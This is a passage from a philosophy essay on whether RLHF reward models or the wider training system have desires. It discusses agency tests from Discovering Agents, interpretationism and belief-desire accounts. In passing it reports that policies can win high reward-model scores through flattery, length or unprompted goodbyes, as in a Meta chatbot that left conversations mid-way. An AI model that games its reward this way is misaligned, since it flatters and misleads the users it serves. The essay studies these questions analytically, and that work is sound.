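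In all four cases the predictor stays fixed and other things change to suit it, but it gains no desire. Premise 4 is false as stated. We could repair it by saying that a state plays the role of a desire *in a system* if the state stays fixed while that system changes things to match it. This is more plausible, but the argument no longer supports its conclusion, because a reward model on its own changes nothing. The argument shows at most that a larger system wants something.

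### A desire in the larger system

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the score has directive content, that the reward model has a desire, and that the larger system of reward model, training algorithm and policy has one.

The claim about directive content is fairly well supported, at least for the amount by which a reply's score exceeds the average, but something can have directive content without having a desire, as a blueprint does. Even if the larger system had a desire, it wouldn't automatically belong to the reward model, just as a woman's desire for coffee doesn't belong to the optic nerve that helps her find the cup.

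The best case for a desire in the larger system comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would change it if the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so the rock isn't an agent.

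Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

so it goes right. If experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will go left. Its change of direction is evidence that it had been going right because of the cheese.

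Policy training passes the same test. In the earlier example, A scored 1.2 and B scored 0.4, and with β at 0.5 the best policy wrote A 83% of the time. If developers swap the two scores and train again, the best policy writes B 83% of the time. Kenton and colleagues themselves count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent. They say the trained policy generally isn't one, because once its weights are frozen it won't adapt when the effects of its actions change.

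Butlin disagrees with them about frozen policies. He thinks a system that can no longer learn is still an agent if its outputs result from the right kind of past learning. But neither account gives any reason to think that any agent that remains after training would be the reward model.

Kenton and colleagues also have a test for what an agent values for its own sake. Roughly, an agent values something in this way if it would still adapt to changes in that thing even when the thing had no further effects. The mouse cares where it stands only because of the cheese. If its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to how slippery the ice was.

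If we ask similar questions about a training system, the answers depend on whether developers freeze the reward model or regularly refit it to raters' new choices.

| Change | Frozen reward model | Reward model that developers refit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the scores to favour B | The policy comes to write B | The policy comes to write B until raters' choices correct the scores |
| Raters come to prefer B | The policy goes on writing A | The policy comes to write B |

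If the system with a frozen reward model wants anything, it wants high scores, regardless of what raters prefer. If the reward model is regularly refitted, the system looks more like it wants raters' approval and seeks high scores as a means to it. But this second system also includes the raters who keep choosing and whoever keeps refitting the model, in addition to the reward model, the algorithm and the policy.

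The reward model fails the test. Its only action is to give a score. Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses a sign in the training algorithm, so that high-scoring replies become less likely. A system that wanted more replies like A, and could adapt to the change, would start giving A low scores. The reward model's scores would stay at 1.2 and 0.4. Refitting it wouldn't change them, because the reversed sign doesn't affect which reply raters choose when they compare A and B.

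Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat with the same problem. It isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater to cool the room. They add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. By the same reasoning, a reward model together with its developers is an agent, since developers who spotted the reversed sign would correct it. But the developers would count as agents without the reward model, so this doesn't show that the reward model itself wants anything.

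### Whose desire would it be?

Anyone who proposes that the larger system has a desire must specify what that system includes. If it includes the reward model, replacing the reward model changes what the system wants; otherwise, the replacement is more like moving the mouse's cheese. The policy behaves the same on either description. Kenton and colleagues' method assigns each agent the quantity it seeks, but this doesn't make the quantity part of the agent, just as the method would assign the cheese to the mouse without making it part of the mouse.

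A single reward model on a server can also score replies for three training runs at once, and it isn't obvious whether that makes one system with a desire or three that share a part. When a run ends, the system breaks up, and users interact only with the policy. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that fine-tuning on people's preferences can give a language model's internal states functions that concern the world. In RLHF, the policy would gain these functions, because it is the model that developers fine-tune.

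Having unclear boundaries doesn't rule out having desires. We say that a firm wants to cut costs, even though it is hard to say exactly which people and buildings make it up. But a firm usually lasts long enough to act on what it wants in many different situations, whereas a training run does one thing and then ends.

Another difficulty is that the desires of the people involved may be enough to explain what happens. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes an agent that maximizes its own preferences from a learning agent that pursues someone else's goal. In the second arrangement, a designer gives the learning agent a signal that reflects the designer's preferences about what should happen. RLHF looks like this arrangement with raters added. On that description, the developers want a policy that people like, the raters like some replies more than others, and the score conveys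 the raters' preferences to the policy.

People's purposes can even give functions to parts of a network that nobody understands. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that an AI component's function depends on what people design, deploy or use the whole system to do, not on its training history. Its example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but the minerals still had the function of forming them, because the structures helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. Similarly, the developers' purpose could give a unit in a reward model the function of helping to make a policy polite, even if no developer knows that the unit exists.

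But the designers' aims don't explain everything. Nobody at Meta wanted a chatbot that said goodbye to people in the middle of a conversation. Someone who knew which replies the heart predictor scored highly might have predicted the goodbyes, but knowing only the developers' aims would not have been enough. This is the best evidence that a training system can have an aim of its own.

Being optimized against is not conclusive evidence that a predictor wants something. If a thermostat's thermometer reads three degrees too low, the thermostat will heat the room to 23 °C when its owner wants 20 °C, and we say that it is faulty, not that it prefers 23 °C. A system can depart from its designers' aims without wanting something else. The evidence is better for policy training than for the thermostat, because a policy can get high scores in many ways, including flattery, length and cheerful goodbyes,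 and training will reinforce whichever of them the policy happens to try.

The system could also have desires even if people gave it its target, because having a desire depends less on where it came from than on what the system is now disposed to do. Nobody chooses to like sugar, and an employee who takes on her manager's project may come to care about it.

### What a reward model would need

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether large language models have beliefs and desires, which they take to require both internal states that represent the world and robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations, but they think the evidence about dispositions is inconclusive. They explain these dispositions by quoting Robert Stalnaker, who holds that someone who desires P is disposed to act in ways that would tend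 to bring P about if her beliefs were true.

A reward model does badly on this second requirement. All it does is produce a number, but such a limited output doesn't by itself rule out desires. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why a human who could act only by writing text shouldn't have beliefs and desires, and much the same is true of someone who could act only by sending numbers. Suppose Ines reads replies and sends out a score for each. She knows that the scores will train a policy, and she wants more warm replies in the world, so she gives A a 10. When she hears about the reversed sign, she gives A a 0. A reward model would give A the same 1.2 both times, whatever effect the score would have on the policy.

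**Control over action.** Developers can give a score control over what happens without changing the reward model. With best-of-n sampling, for instance, the score determines which reply the user receives. But the control belongs to the sampling program and the reward model together, and unlike Ines, the reward model still doesn't choose its scores for their effects.

Someone who wants a thing can usually try another way of getting it when the first doesn't work. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have desires. A small change in the wording of a question can make a chatbot behave very differently, so it is hard to see the chatbot as using a range of means to reach one goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own desires, or a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, might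 explain the varied behaviour.

A reward model's scores can be quite steady when the wording changes, but the model has no actions to choose between. The smallest fix is to attach it to a search program that can draft a reply, ask the user a question or look something up, and that keeps going until it finds a course of action that leads to a high score. Best-of-n sampling is too simple. Butlin says that systems that only learn which of several options gives the most reward are not generally agents, because their choices don't affect what situation they face next. A search that plans several turns of a conversation has to consider how each choice affects the next situation.

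Desires guide action only in combination with beliefs. Someone who wants to make tea needs some idea where the kettle is. Engineers have long built agents that store beliefs, desires and intentions separately. A survey of such work, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), finds only a few that learn their desires from data. In one, a neural network trained on beliefs and actions replaces hand-written rules for desires.

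So a learned network can play the role of a desire in an agent, and developers could use a reward model this way without changing its weights. Another part of the agent would predict the effects of each possible reply, for instance that suggesting a quick practice run would calm the speaker. The reward model would score the conversation likely to follow each reply, and the agent would choose by comparing the scores. The agent would then have something like a desire for conversations that raters would like, with the reward model as the part that evaluates outcomes.

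The closest existing systems are language agents, which use a language model to plan and act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories imply that such agents have beliefs and desires, partly because their designers use English sentences to fill those roles. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They point out that a user sets the agent's goals, that each session starts afresh, and that training gives agents shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, without a clear hierarchy of goals. These objections would apply less fully to an agent built around a reward model, because the same network would evaluate outcomes in every session, although its developers would still have chosen the goal.

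One condition for wanting something is sensitivity to whether the goal is met. Not every desire fades once it is satisfied, but people normally behave differently when they have what they want. A person who has just drunk three cups of coffee, for example, probably doesn't want a fourth. Even a thermostat meets this condition, since it turns the heating off when the room is warm enough. A reward model, however, gives A the same score the thousandth time as the first. To meet the condition, it would need an extra input that records what the policy now writes, or whether the speaker did calm down, and its scores would have to respond to that input. If it wanted about half of all replies to be warm, its score for A should drop once the policy passed 50%.

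In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) reports that sceptics about robots ask why a mere artifact, however complicated, should be able to act of its own accord. Butlin answers that a system can gain goals by learning from the later effects of its own outputs. If the system merely copies examples of good choices, it doesn't gain the goal, even if it ends up behaving exactly like a system that has it.

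An ordinary reward model learns from examples of raters' choices. The smallest change that would meet Butlin's condition is to train it on a different signal. Suppose 69% of raters prefer A, but developers stop using raters' choices and instead reward the reward model for the share of A in the policy's later replies. They do this over many rounds, so each set of scores affects which replies the reward model sees next.

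| A's lead over B | Share of raters it predicts will choose A | Share of A in the policy's replies, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | 83% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

The accurate prediction is a lead of 0.8 for A over B, but the reward model would learn to widen it to 2 or more, because a wider lead produces more replies like A. If a programmer then reversed the sign in the policy's training algorithm and the rounds continued, the reward model would learn to score B above A. Like Ines, it would give scores for the sake of their effects.

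Such a network would be a much better candidate for having a desire, although it would no longer be a predictor of raters' preferences. The original argument went wrong because the desire, if it is one, would come from optimizing the reward model for the effects of its scores. RLHF only optimizes a policy against those scores, which would not produce the desire.

### If a useful attribution is enough

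Some philosophers would say that these conditions are too strict. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them. On this view, there is no further question about whether the desire is really there. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes an attempt by Orseau and colleagues to quantify this idea. Their method calculates the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device", but they tested it only in small grid worlds.

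Under interpretationism, people can't attribute desires to whatever they like. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives three criteria for a good explanation: its predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to work out.

For example, saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts almost nothing, because nothing tells us in advance when the apple will want this. But if we know that a friend wants coffee and believes the café is open, we can predict what she will do far more easily than we could from the physics of her body. Lederman and Mahowald add that people can be wrong about which explanations are good. Someone might talk for an hour to ELIZA, an early chatbot, and conclude that it had beliefs, but we can predict its mistakes better if we explain its replies as stock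 answers that it looks up.

An engineer might explain a reward model's scores by saying that it loves bullet points, or that it expects raters to love them. Both explanations are easy to use and predict the same scores, perhaps very well. They differ only when the effects of the scores change. Suppose the sign of the reward is reversed, so that training steers a policy toward low-scoring responses. A reward model that wanted there to be more bullet points should then give them low scores, and it doesn't. An interpretationist should therefore prefer the explanation that it expects raters to love bullet points.

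That explanation may still bring in a different desire. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, since neither predicts any action without the other. If the reward model expects raters to choose A, we also need a desire that leads it to give A the higher score, and the obvious candidate is a desire to predict raters accurately. But attributing that desire tells us nothing more than saying that the network outputs its prediction, and we could equally say that a thermometer wants to report the temperature honestly.

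For an interpretationist, the larger training system is a more promising candidate for having wants. If we assume it wants high scores, we can predict that when the reward model scores replies too highly for using exclamation marks, the policy will probably end up using a lot of them. Such predictions are easy to make and apply to many policies and reward models. However, we can make the same prediction just as easily by saying that the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

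Lederman and Mahowald say that whether an explanation is good enough may depend on the alternatives. The alternative for a chatbot is a long account of its weights and training data that nobody could use in practice, so an explanation in terms of beliefs can be worth having. Because one sentence about the algorithm is enough to explain the training system, the interpretationist case for desires is weaker there than for the chatbot it produces.

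An interpretationist may still conclude that the training system has desires. That claim is weaker than it seems because, as Lederman and Mahowald stress, interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have desires and doesn't require them to be conscious or intelligent.

A system's choices may not settle how much it wants anything. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, defends a form of interpretationism on which the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best makes sense of how she is disposed to act, given her evidence. But it is difficult to tell from people's choices how strong their desires are. In Williams's example, Bob hates nearly everything, but hates running slightly less than television. Bob* loves nearly everything, and loves running slightly more than television. Offered the choice, both go running. In general, adding the same amount to the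 strength of all someone's desires, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, makes no difference to what she chooses.

A training system raises the same problem. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the best policy, and neither does doubling both β and every score. We could not tell from the system's behaviour whether it delights in A or loathes every possible reply and finds A the least bad. Williams solves this problem for people by requiring an interpretation to fit their pleasant and unpleasant feelings too. Unless a training system also has feelings, an interpretationist can say that it wants A more than B, but not that it wants A very much.
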